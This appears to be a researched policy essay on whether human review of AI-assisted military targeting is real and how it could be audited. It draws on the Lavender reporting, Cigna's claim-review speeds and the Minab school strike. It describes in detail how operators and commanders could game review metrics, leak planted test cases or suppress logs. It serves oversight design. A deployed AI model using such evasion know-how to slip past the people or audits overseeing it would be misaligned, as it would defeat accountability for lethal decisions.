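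People may also review more carefully when they have a reason to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answers. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. Officers may therefore review more carefully if they are held responsible for their mistakes, but this is less likely if they are mainly held responsible for delays.

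More accurate software can make the problem worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. As targeting software improves, operators may therefore catch a smaller share of its remaining errors.

In the aircraft experiment, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so the researchers could see when they changed their minds. A control station could do something similar in a sample of engagements by hiding the software's classification until the operator had entered one, then logging both. This would take extra time, and an operator who knew that most proposed targets were tanks could type "tank" every time without looking.

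### What a clock can expose

Sometimes timing alone shows that nobody reviewed a case. Cigna, a large American health insurer, used a system called PXDX to check whether the company accepted the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed the refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

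ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours. Spending one minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months.

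The figures came from internal documents, including monthly scorecards that showed Cigna's doctors how fast they had cleared cases. A company could hide careless reviews more easily by not measuring their speed. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to give details. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care.

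Patients could appeal a refusal, which provided a check on the doctor's decision. One man appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a vitamin D test, and an outside doctor eventually found the test had been necessary. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Someone killed in an air strike cannot appeal, so an army has even less chance to learn that an approval was wrong.

The best-known military figure for review time, about 20 seconds, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. The investigation described Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, four of whom said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

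One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day, according to Common Dreams. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, which makes the practice sound better established than one person's account can show.

Abraham's sources said analysts had manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and found about 90% of them correct. The army then authorised officers to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, the software wrongly marked about 3,700. The true number could be higher or lower, because the check was only as reliable as the analysts' own intelligence and because, according to B., the number of people marked changed with the threshold the army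 chose.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It told The Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm.

A directive shows what analysts should have done, so it does not rule out B.'s account of what he did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, found the two accounts at least partly compatible and asked whether anyone vetted the targets after the machine produced them. Kahn and colleagues, citing other reporting from 2024, think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points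 out that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

The 20-second figure therefore comes from interviews, while ProPublica had company records for the 1.2-second figure. Console logs could show whether B. was typical. They would have to cover everyone who handled a target, because someone else might have spent an hour on it before or after him. An auditor could also compare the officers' rejection rate with the software's error rate. If 10% of the names were wrong and officers rejected only 1% of all names, they stopped at most a tenth of the errors.

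Even complete logs would be stronger evidence that a review was not real than that it was. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a longer time does not prove that anyone read the file.

### Numbers an operator can imitate

An army embarrassed by short reviews could disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds, but operators could wait without reviewing the case. An auditor could learn more from how much review times vary. Difficult cases should take longer than easy ones, so hundreds of approvals at 31 seconds would suggest that operators were waiting for the button. The station could also log which images operators opened and where they zoomed in. But an operator who learned what the auditor was looking for could vary the delay and open a few images without studying them. Longer minimums would also delay careful operators, and commanders would resist them in a fast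 campaign such as the 2026 war against Iran.

The displayed-information metric is even easier to raise, because engineers can take it to 100% just by redesigning the screen.

Rejection rates look harder to fake because an operator has to refuse something. In an invented example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 5% at random. On average, these 50 rejections include 5 wrong recommendations and 45 sound ones. A second reviewer studies each case and rejects 78 recommendations (7.8%), of which 60 are wrong and 18 are sound.

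A headquarters that saw rates of 5% and 7.8% might think both reviewers were doing their jobs. If it then set 7.8% as the expected rate, the random reviewer could easily match it.

| | Rejects 5% at random | Rejects 7.8% at random | Reviews carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | 5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Wrong recommendations stopped | 5 | about 8 | 60 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 45 | about 70 | 18 |
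| Wrong recommendations approved | 95 | about 92 | 40 |

A real operator would probably refuse minor targets that no commander was likely to ask about, rather than choose completely at random. This would raise the refusal rate with little risk to the operator's reputation.

### How much of the outcome depends on the person

Engineers have also tried to measure how much difference the human makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's share of causal responsibility for an outcome as

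Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

In their weapon example, *Z* is whether the system engages an object and *Y* is whether the software classified it as a target. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. An outcome equally likely to go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the software's classification is known. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that the software does not account for.

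The operator's responsibility is one if the outcome has no connection with the software's classification. If the operator always follows the software, its classification completely predicts the outcome, so the operator's responsibility is zero. The approval share would still be 100%, because a person pressed the button every time.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 objects and classifies half of them as targets. An operator who agrees every time scores 0. One who overrules the software on a random 5% of each half scores about 0.29, because 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain out of 1. An operator who decides every case by coin toss scores 1.

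The measure captures an operator's influence rather than care, so a conscientious operator who checks every object and finds that the software was right also scores 0. Douer and Meyer intended it mainly to help designers and policymakers compare systems by how much a person contributes on average. An army that used it to grade operators would reward arbitrary disagreement with the software.

An incomplete log could also make the measure useless. If the log contains only objects the software proposed as targets, *Y* is the same in every entry, so knowing it removes no uncertainty. Anyone who rejected even one proposal would score 1. Auditors would also need records of the objects the software classified as harmless.

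Douer and Meyer also assume that the system's behaviour is statistically stable over time, which is unlikely in a war against an enemy that adapts. In their weapon example, the operator knows how accurate the software is and sees something the software does not, such as an optical image when the software uses radio signals. An operator who sees only the software's output has much less to contribute. They find that the human share is often low even when the person has major functions, and conclude that promises to keep a human in the loop can mislead.

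A composite score of several measures might be harder to game, since a unit would have to improve them all. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. It rates from 0 to 1 how well a state understands the weapon (weighted 0.25), can predict its actions (0.25), can override it (0.30) and can audit it afterwards (0.10), and how much time the state has to intervene (0.10).

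A weapon can get a high total score despite a serious weakness in one component. In an example from Nayak and colleagues, a weapon with full marks on everything except override, where it gets 0.60, scores 0.88 in total. It passes their threshold of 0.875, although the calculation behind that threshold requires about 0.93 for override. They therefore require a separate check of each component.

The same weights would let a weapon pass with no log. Full marks for audit require a log that someone outside the unit can review, but a weapon that scored zero on audit and full marks on everything else would still total 0.90. Nayak and colleagues call the weights illustrative, and other weights would produce different weaknesses. Their score also measures what a system allows people to do, so it could not show that an operator never used the override.

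### Planting known errors

Airport security tests screeners with cases whose answers are already known. Software adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the machine shows that the threat was artificial. Otherwise, it records a miss. Managers can then estimate how often each screener would detect a real weapon.

An army could similarly mix false targets with real recommendations and count how many of the false ones operators reject. If it planted 40 in the invented example, the reviewer who rejects 5% at random would reject 2 of them on average, while the careful reviewer, who catches 60% of errors, would reject 24. The random reviewer would almost never reject that many by chance.

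The planted test is harder to game than the other metrics because the operator doesn't know which cases are planted. An operator who rejected cases at random would have to turn down 60% of all recommendations to catch 24 of the 40 planted ones. That would include about 540 of the 900 sound recommendations, and headquarters would notice immediately.

A small unit might need months to collect a useful sample. With only five planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch one or none about 9% of the time and could look careless through bad luck. Pooling several operators' results would give a more reliable figure for the unit but could hide one person who approved everything.

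The test stops working if operators can recognise the planted cases. A false target may stand out because it has no surveillance history, is missing from another unit's database or has an unusual file name. Operators who have seen a test image before may remember it and tell the next shift. A commander who knows the test schedule can help even more easily by warning operators in advance.

The test can fail even if only some of the cases leak. If the random reviewer learns in advance about 20 of the 40, he will catch those 20 and on average one of the rest. His 21 catches look much like the careful reviewer's 24. Investigators might later expose him by comparing his score with his performance on real errors. If he caught half of the planted targets but almost none of the real errors discovered after attacks, he probably knew about some of the planted targets in advance.

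People outside the unit should therefore choose the planted cases. Before each shift, they could send inspectors a hash of the list combined with a random number. The unit could not later claim that an embarrassing approval of a real target was a test, because that target would not be on the list. The hash would prove that the list had not changed, but not that it had stayed secret.

Choosing realistic errors is just as important. Abraham's sources said that Lavender had wrongly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. An officer who checked only that each target was a man would catch all 40 planted targets if they were women, but none if they were men who had acquired a militant's old phone. To plant a representative mixture, the army would have to investigate past attacks honestly to learn what mistakes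 its software makes.

Testing can also change how carefully people look. People searching images tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If one real recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, 40 planted errors would make errors far more common and might keep the operator alert. That would be a good reason to run the tests, but the score would overstate how well the operator worked without them.

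If an operator approves a false target during a test in live operations, the approval could lead to an attack on a real place. Airport tests do not carry this risk, because missing a picture of a gun harms nobody. The control station would need an automatic block that stopped the attack every time an operator approved a false target. The false target would also have to stay off other units' maps, or a crew that did not know about the test might attack it.

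The block could be dangerous, because an operator who suspected that a strange target was a test might approve it, expecting the system to stop the attack. Soldiers under fire would also lose time on targets that did not exist. Planting errors makes more sense for strikes that staff prepare days ahead, because the organisers can withdraw the false target before anyone loads an aircraft. Simulator tests avoid the danger, but operators know they are in a simulator and may be more careful than usual.

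Instead of testing reviewers with false targets, an army could have a second team review a random sample of real ones without seeing the software's recommendation or the first operator's decision. Frequent disagreement would suggest that one or both teams were reviewing poorly. This would test whether reviewers examine the evidence, but it could miss errors in the evidence itself, since two teams with the same faulty intelligence could easily agree on the wrong house.

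### Whether the click is the right thing to measure

Some military researchers would object to this approach. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that the idea of meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. They expect the human role to move from control to command as machines become more autonomous. They draw on mission command, a philosophy many Western armies profess, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates with the details.

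If people exercise control mainly in planning and command, an audit that counts clicks will miss most of it. Researchers have long disagreed about where control is exercised. Nayak and colleagues summarise Roff and Moyes as requiring deliberate judgement over each engagement, while Ekelhof describes control as spread across the whole process of choosing and attacking targets.

The Lavender case partly supports the objection. By Abraham's account, the most important decisions were to set the score at which a person became a target and to let officers adopt the software's lists without checking the intelligence. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name was working within that policy. Auditors reviewing his clicks might blame him for a choice his superiors had made.

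But the plan does not determine how many errors get through. In the invented example, with the same software and orders, one reviewer lets through 40 wrong recommendations and another lets through 95. A commander who accepts a 10% error rate, expecting operators to catch most of the mistakes, needs to know whether they do. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list monitoring the situation and its progress among the functions of mission command.

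Governments also often cite individual review to defend their conduct. The IDF responded to the Lavender report partly by saying that analysts examine targets independently. An army that makes this claim has little reason to object when an auditor checks whether those examinations took place.

The objection is stronger when nobody promises to review each engagement, as with a weapon that selects targets within limits set beforehand. In that case, an audit should examine the command decision. The log could record who set the software's threshold, what error rate they accepted, what evidence they had and how long the authorisation lasted. An auditor could later compare the accepted error rate with the rate investigators found.

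Commanders can also review plans in name only, by signing a risk assessment they have not read. Planted errors would do little to detect this, because a commander approves far fewer plans than an operator approves targets, and a false assumption in a real plan could make a whole operation go wrong.

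## How careers and command pressure act on logged units and on the logs

An operator who approves a target without looking usually has a reason to hurry, and automated logging doesn't remove it. Officers' careers can depend on the review rate just as much when a machine records it, and headquarters can still make clear that it wants a rate of 95%. The generals who answered Kinnard's survey and the officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras described both pressures on people who reported their own figures. When a machine keeps the record, the same pressures act on operators at the console and on the people who decide what to count and who may see the logs.

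### Work that nobody measures

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of pressure in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others, and the worker divides effort among the tasks according to what each one pays and how hard it is. Rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one if working harder at one makes it harder to put extra effort into the other.

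A simplified version shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose an operator puts effort *m* into what the log counts, such as clearing proposals on time, and effort *u* into scrutiny, which the log can't count. Each unit of *m* earns a reward *a* from the commander. Each unit of *u* earns only *b*, the operator's own satisfaction in doing the job properly. The effort costs the operator

½*m*² + ½*u*² + *kmu*,

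where *k*, a number between −1 and 1, measures how strongly the tasks compete. An operator who weighs the rewards against the cost will choose

*u* = (*b* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²),

or no scrutiny at all if this is negative.

When *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, raising *a* from 1 to 1.5 doubles the measured effort and halves the scrutiny, and at *a* = 2 the scrutiny stops. If *k* is zero, what the commander offers does not affect scrutiny. If *k* is negative, meaning that one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task increases scrutiny.

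In Holmström and Milgrom's full model, random measurement errors weaken the case for strong rewards because they make a worker's pay depend partly on luck. A precise log reduces this problem. A commander who trusts the logged numbers may give them more weight, so better logging of clicks could lead to less scrutiny. Holmström and Milgrom also showed that an employer who can't measure an important task may do best to pay a flat wage rather than reward the task it can measure. An army following this advice would log reviews but not rank anyone by them.

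### Teachers, nurses and truck drivers

Researchers have studied whether tasks compete by looking at civilian jobs where machine records replaced workers' own reports. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011) studied one-teacher village schools run by the charity Seva Mandir in Rajasthan, India. Before the experiment, teachers were absent 44% of the time. In 57 randomly chosen schools, the charity gave the teacher a camera with a sealed date and time function, and a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the pictures were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

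Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in 56 comparison schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees. A separate team made one unannounced visit a month to every school, so the researchers did not have to rely on the cameras. Over 30 months, the visitors found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the others. The researchers could compare a visit with that day's photographs in 1,337 cases. In 54 of them (4%), the teacher had left between two valid photographs.

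Teaching, the unmeasured work, did not suffer. When a school was open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as those without, and after a year their pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest that teaching takes little extra effort once the teacher is at school. In the simplified model, this means *k* was zero or negative.

However, the cameras were paired with attendance bonuses, which seem to explain most of the effect. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer earn a bonus by coming in on its last days. Attendance among such teachers jumped when the next month began, but not among those who had already worked more than ten days. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the financial incentive alone can explain the whole difference between the two groups of schools. Their experiment is therefore poor evidence that recording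 people changes their behaviour when the record has no consequences.

Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme with government nurses, described in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008). Three times a day, nurses had to sign a register fixed to the health centre's wall and stamp it with a locked, password-protected time-stamping machine. The local health administration announced that it would dock the pay of nurses absent on more than half of the monitored days, and suspend them if they did it again. The main comparison was between 33 single-nurse centres monitored on Mondays and 39 that were not.

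From May to October 2006, unannounced visitors found 59% of the monitored nurses present on Mondays, compared with 30% of the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, both figures were 43%.

A nurse could write in the register that she had been at a meeting or doing survey work, and the day then counted as attendance. Her supervisors, who paid her salary, were supposed to verify these "exempt days", and nobody else could. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the administration appears to have undermined the scheme by letting nurses claim more and more exemptions. The exemptions changed which days counted as absences but left the time stamps unaltered.

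J-PAL, the research centre behind the study, concludes in its summary *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* that such schemes quickly fail if supervisors have any discretion over the incentives. One district can't establish a rule that broad, but the contrast with the schools is striking. The charity paid the teachers itself and wanted to know which of them were absent, whereas the health administration had agreed to the monitoring but apparently did not want its results. J-PAL adds that no more patients came even while nurses' attendance was up.

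Trucking is the clearest case of competing tasks. American rules limit truck drivers' working hours, and many drivers used to record them on paper. On 18 December 2017 the Department of Transportation began requiring electronic logging devices in nearly all semi-trucks. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller studied the effect using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They compared smaller carriers, which had mostly waited for the mandate, with eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier.

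Single-truck carriers had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. They also had 26% more violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding and following too closely. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott attributes this increase to drivers trying to work faster because the devices cut their productivity. The department had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes a year, but crashes among small carriers did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking reports the study's estimate of a 9% rise for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

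Steve Bryan, who ran the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite. In CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he says that speeding violations across the industry fell dramatically between the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 and the eight months after. But drivers were already under the mandate for more than three of the first eight months, and a change among small carriers may not show up in an industry-wide total. Scott, Balthrop and Miller's comparison is stronger evidence, although roadside inspections depend partly on whom officers choose to stop.

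Drivers kept falsifying their hours. Transport Topics reports that violations for false logs rose fairly steadily from summer 2018 to spring 2020. A speaker at an industry briefing thought that inspectors were catching false entries that paper logs would have hidden.

An operator's job can resemble the teacher's or the driver's, depending on how many proposals arrive. If two arrive in a shift and the operator has to sit in front of each for ten minutes, studying the images takes little more effort than staring past them. If a hundred arrive, every minute of scrutiny reduces the number of targets the operator can clear, much as slowing down reduces the miles a driver can cover. The same log could therefore improve reviews in a quiet month and worsen them during an offensive.

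### A pace that leaves no time

Suppose a proper review takes one minute, so a unit's one operator can properly review 60 engagements in an hour. If headquarters demands 100 in that hour, the operator must either let 40 go ahead without review or give each of the 100 only 36 seconds. The log will accurately record the shortfall under the operator's name but won't name the general who set the pace, just as the Army's training records did not name whoever had ordered more training than companies had time for.

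An engagement log would have to include the order that set the pace, the length of the queue and the number of people on duty. An auditor could then work out whether a 95% rate of proper review was possible. Machines can easily record this information, but commanders have an interest in leaving it out.

The air campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how quickly forces can strike targets. CENTCOM claimed to have struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, Homeland Security News Wire notes, or one every 86 seconds on average. Each decision could have taken longer than that, because many teams work at once and staff can prepare targets long in advance.

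The better evidence about haste comes from anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation of one strike. They told Bloomberg, in an investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), that the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to settle the target list. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in past conflicts. People involved in the Pentagon investigation, also speaking anonymously, said that much of the work now took several minutes in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data inputs.

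### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times counted more than 150 people killed, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the Minab school strike as parts of an American Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show walls and entrances separating the two by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings on the ground. American investigators have said that US forces were probably responsible. The US government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September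 2026.

The explanations for the error are less certain because they come from unnamed officials, whose accounts outsiders cannot check. They told Bloomberg that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the site as a military facility. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, and the officials could not say why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

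Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a more serious allegation from CNN's sources. Three people said the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some of those targets anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the allegation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a separate CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

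Officials say the false classification was already in the database when staff fed it into Maven, and nobody has shown that AI picked out the school. The complaint is that people relied on the software to catch an old human mistake.

A log that began at the launch crew's console would have missed nearly all of this. It would have shown a listed military target, a valid order and two launches. The 2019 note would have been in another system, and the crew would have appeared to exercise exemplary human control. If CNN's sources are right, though, the most important event was that someone with authority went ahead despite a warning on file. A log could record this very well by storing each warning, whether the station displayed it, who overrode it and what reason they typed.

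An auditor could then calculate the share of approved targets that had an unanswered warning. A commander could lower that share only by rechecking the targets, slowing the campaign or having the warnings switched off, so the log should also record changes to the warning settings. It would also be useful to log the age of the newest image, which a machine can fill in without anyone's judgement. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff had relied on images about seven years old.

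### Changing the rule instead of the record

Superiors can change a standard that a unit can't meet. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. One official told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The report describes no decision, and the official has a point about speed and jamming, but dropping the requirement would alter every metric built on it.

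Suppose the new rule required approval only for targets near civilians, and 62 of the unit's 100 engagements fell into that class. If all 60 reviewed engagements were among those 62, the unit would report 97% without reviewing any more targets. Nobody would have falsified or omitted an entry. An auditor with the underlying log could still calculate the old figure alongside the new one, which is a good reason to store raw events and not just a field marked "compliant".

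People can game a vague standard without changing it. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, and that whether it applies depends on where one draws the loop. His example is adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only supervises if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to replace the phrase with "meaningful human control", established at several stages of a system's development and use.

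Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026) points out in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in making them. Hegseth's statement could be true whether a person deliberates for an hour or clicks to approve a target within a second.

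Superiors can also change the rule less visibly by granting exemptions, which was all the nurses' supervisors needed to do. A unit's superior could declare that a review was impracticable because of enemy fire, a lost link or an urgent request from allied troops, and often that would be correct. The log should keep exempt engagements in the total and name the person who granted each exemption, and someone who doesn't answer to that person should check a sample. If 37 of 100 engagements were exempt, the unit would then have to report 60 reviewed, 37 exempt and three unreviewed. Headquarters would be unlikely to mistake this for the 95% review rate that results from leaving out the exemptions.

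### Who keeps the log

Whoever holds the log can limit what others learn from it, so the choice of custodian matters as much as the seal. Five kinds of custodian are plausible.

| Custodian | What it can see | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The firing unit | Everything, including circumstances that the log leaves out | The commander whose performance the figure describes |
| A separate military office | Full records from many units, if its staff have clearance | The defence minister, who controls its staff and its access |
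| An inspector general | Full records, witnesses and complaints | In the United States, the defence secretary for some inquiries, and the president by dismissal |
| A legislature | What the ministry supplies or a majority can compel | A majority that prefers not to ask, or a government that pleads secrecy |
| An international body | Hashes, any records the state releases, and outside evidence | The state, by refusing access |

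The unit understands its own engagements best. It may know, for example, that the operator had already watched a building for an hour or that a sensor was failing. But it also has the strongest motive to shape the record, so while it can keep a working copy, auditors should use a copy stored outside the unit.

A separate office inside the military has no stake in one unit's figure and can compare units. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which helped plan attacks and assessed the damage afterwards, were something like this. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several of the teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, says officials later refilled a handful of posts.

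No member of that staff reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to officials in the investigation. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials blamed the missing review on the cuts and on a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. It is unclear whether the team would have noticed the school. But the episode shows that a minister can disable an internal custodian without altering any records, by cutting its staff and excluding it from planning and operations.

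The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed these arrangements in May 2026. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that the review found staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform to manage civilian-harm data had ended, and a senior steering committee no longer met. Federal law still requires the department to operate its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. If the center had kept an engagement log, it would have lost the staff maintaining it and possibly the database within a year or so, despite that requirement.

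The inspector general's ability to publish such findings counts in the office's favour. The office can read files, question witnesses and take complaints, which is how the Baghuz case first got attention. But the Inspector General Act limits its independence. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence if he judges that stopping it is necessary for national security, and engagement logs could easily fall into that class. If he does, the inspector general must inform Congress within 30 days. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but she did not reinstate them.

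A legislature is outside the chain of command and can make logging a legal duty, but its individual members can only ask for information. On 12 March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Six months later the Pentagon had still not released its findings. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers sent another letter in September about possible errors in AI-assisted operations.

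On 16 September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that can't pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The witnesses offered arguments but no new evidence about particular strikes. They also pointed out that the annual civilian-casualty report Congress requires under Section 1057 does not have to state whether AI contributed to an incident.

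Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. This would be useful, but the Pentagon can report only what someone has recorded, and CENTCOM has already said it had no way of knowing for one strike in Iraq. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was collecting data to verify the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that even when the data exist, complex systems can make it hard to reconstruct a recommendation.

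A government can keep out an international body more easily than any other investigator, but has the most trouble dismissing its findings. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to consider the Minab strike a war crime, and that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The White House responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record. *Minab Bloodshed* (Republic World, 2026) reports that the UN's human rights office had said in March that the forces that carried out the attack were responsible for investigating it.

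That principle lets the attacker choose the investigator. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ordered the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike, heads the command that carried it out. He promised Congress transparency in May. Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for several months. It may have been thorough and candid, but the Pentagon has not released it, so outsiders know its apparent findings only from what leakers chose to disclose.

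The unit, the separate office and the inspector general all depend in some way on the same defence secretary, so dividing custody of a log among them protects it from a colonel but not from the secretary. Sending the hashes abroad or to a legislature as each engagement happened, while the full records stayed with the military, would help more. The secretary could still refuse to open a record but could not deny that it existed or replace it undetected, and a legislature could count the refusals.

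### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have good reasons to keep engagement logs from the public. The video shows how well a sensor sees at a given distance and through smoke. An enemy could learn from review times how quickly he must move after a drone finds him. A record of why the software classified a truck as a launcher would help him disguise launchers. Logs can also expose informants and intelligence that allies shared in confidence, and releasing operators' names could put their families at risk.

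These arguments are strong against publishing records during a war but much weaker against showing them to an inspector with a security clearance, and they weaken with time as tactics and equipment change. They also apply less to totals. CENTCOM announced how many targets it struck on the first day, so it can't have considered that number too dangerous to reveal. It could presumably also have said how many of those targets carried an unanswered warning.

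Secrecy also protects people from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves. The 2009 US executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but officials in the same government apply the rule. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

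### Logs for learning instead of promotion

If rewards for logged numbers distort the work, an army could use the log to find mistakes and keep it away from promotion boards. Many American airlines use their flight recorders this way, downloading data from routine flights to look for problems such as landing approaches that are too fast. Federal rules generally bar the aviation regulator from using data from approved programmes to punish the airline or its crew, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

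An army could use logs to find the kinds of target that operators misjudge, the hours at which they stop opening images and the warnings that everybody ignores. Feldstein proposed after-action reviews that compare the intended target with what the weapon hit. An operator who expects help will also explain a bad decision more candidly than one who expects a reprimand, and the log can't supply that explanation.

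The comparison with airlines is weak because pilots can die in their own crashes and so want the errors found, while operators and commanders far from the target share little of that danger. There is also reason to doubt that a log without consequences would change much, since the bonus for teachers in Rajasthan seems to have mattered more than the cameras. And families of the dead in Minab would rightly object if "learning" meant that nobody could ever be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

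A sensible compromise would attach consequences to the record's integrity rather than to the review rate. An army could discipline a commander whose recorders were off, whose files disappeared or whose staff overrode warnings without giving a reason. Machines can measure all of these, and keeping a recorder running takes little attention away from scrutiny, so *k* is close to zero in the simplified model. Evidence of a deliberate violation would go to investigators, as it does now. The army could judge scrutiny by planting errors, running second reviews and pooling several operators' results.

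Generals would still be tempted to rank their units by any figure they saw. An office outside the chain of command could withhold unit-level rates and tell generals only what errors it found and how to correct them. Commanders would object that they can't fix a careless unit without knowing which one it is. The office could tell the unit's immediate commander in confidence and alert higher headquarters only if the problem continued. That would give the commander time to ask for more operators or a slower pace before the figure could hurt anyone's career.
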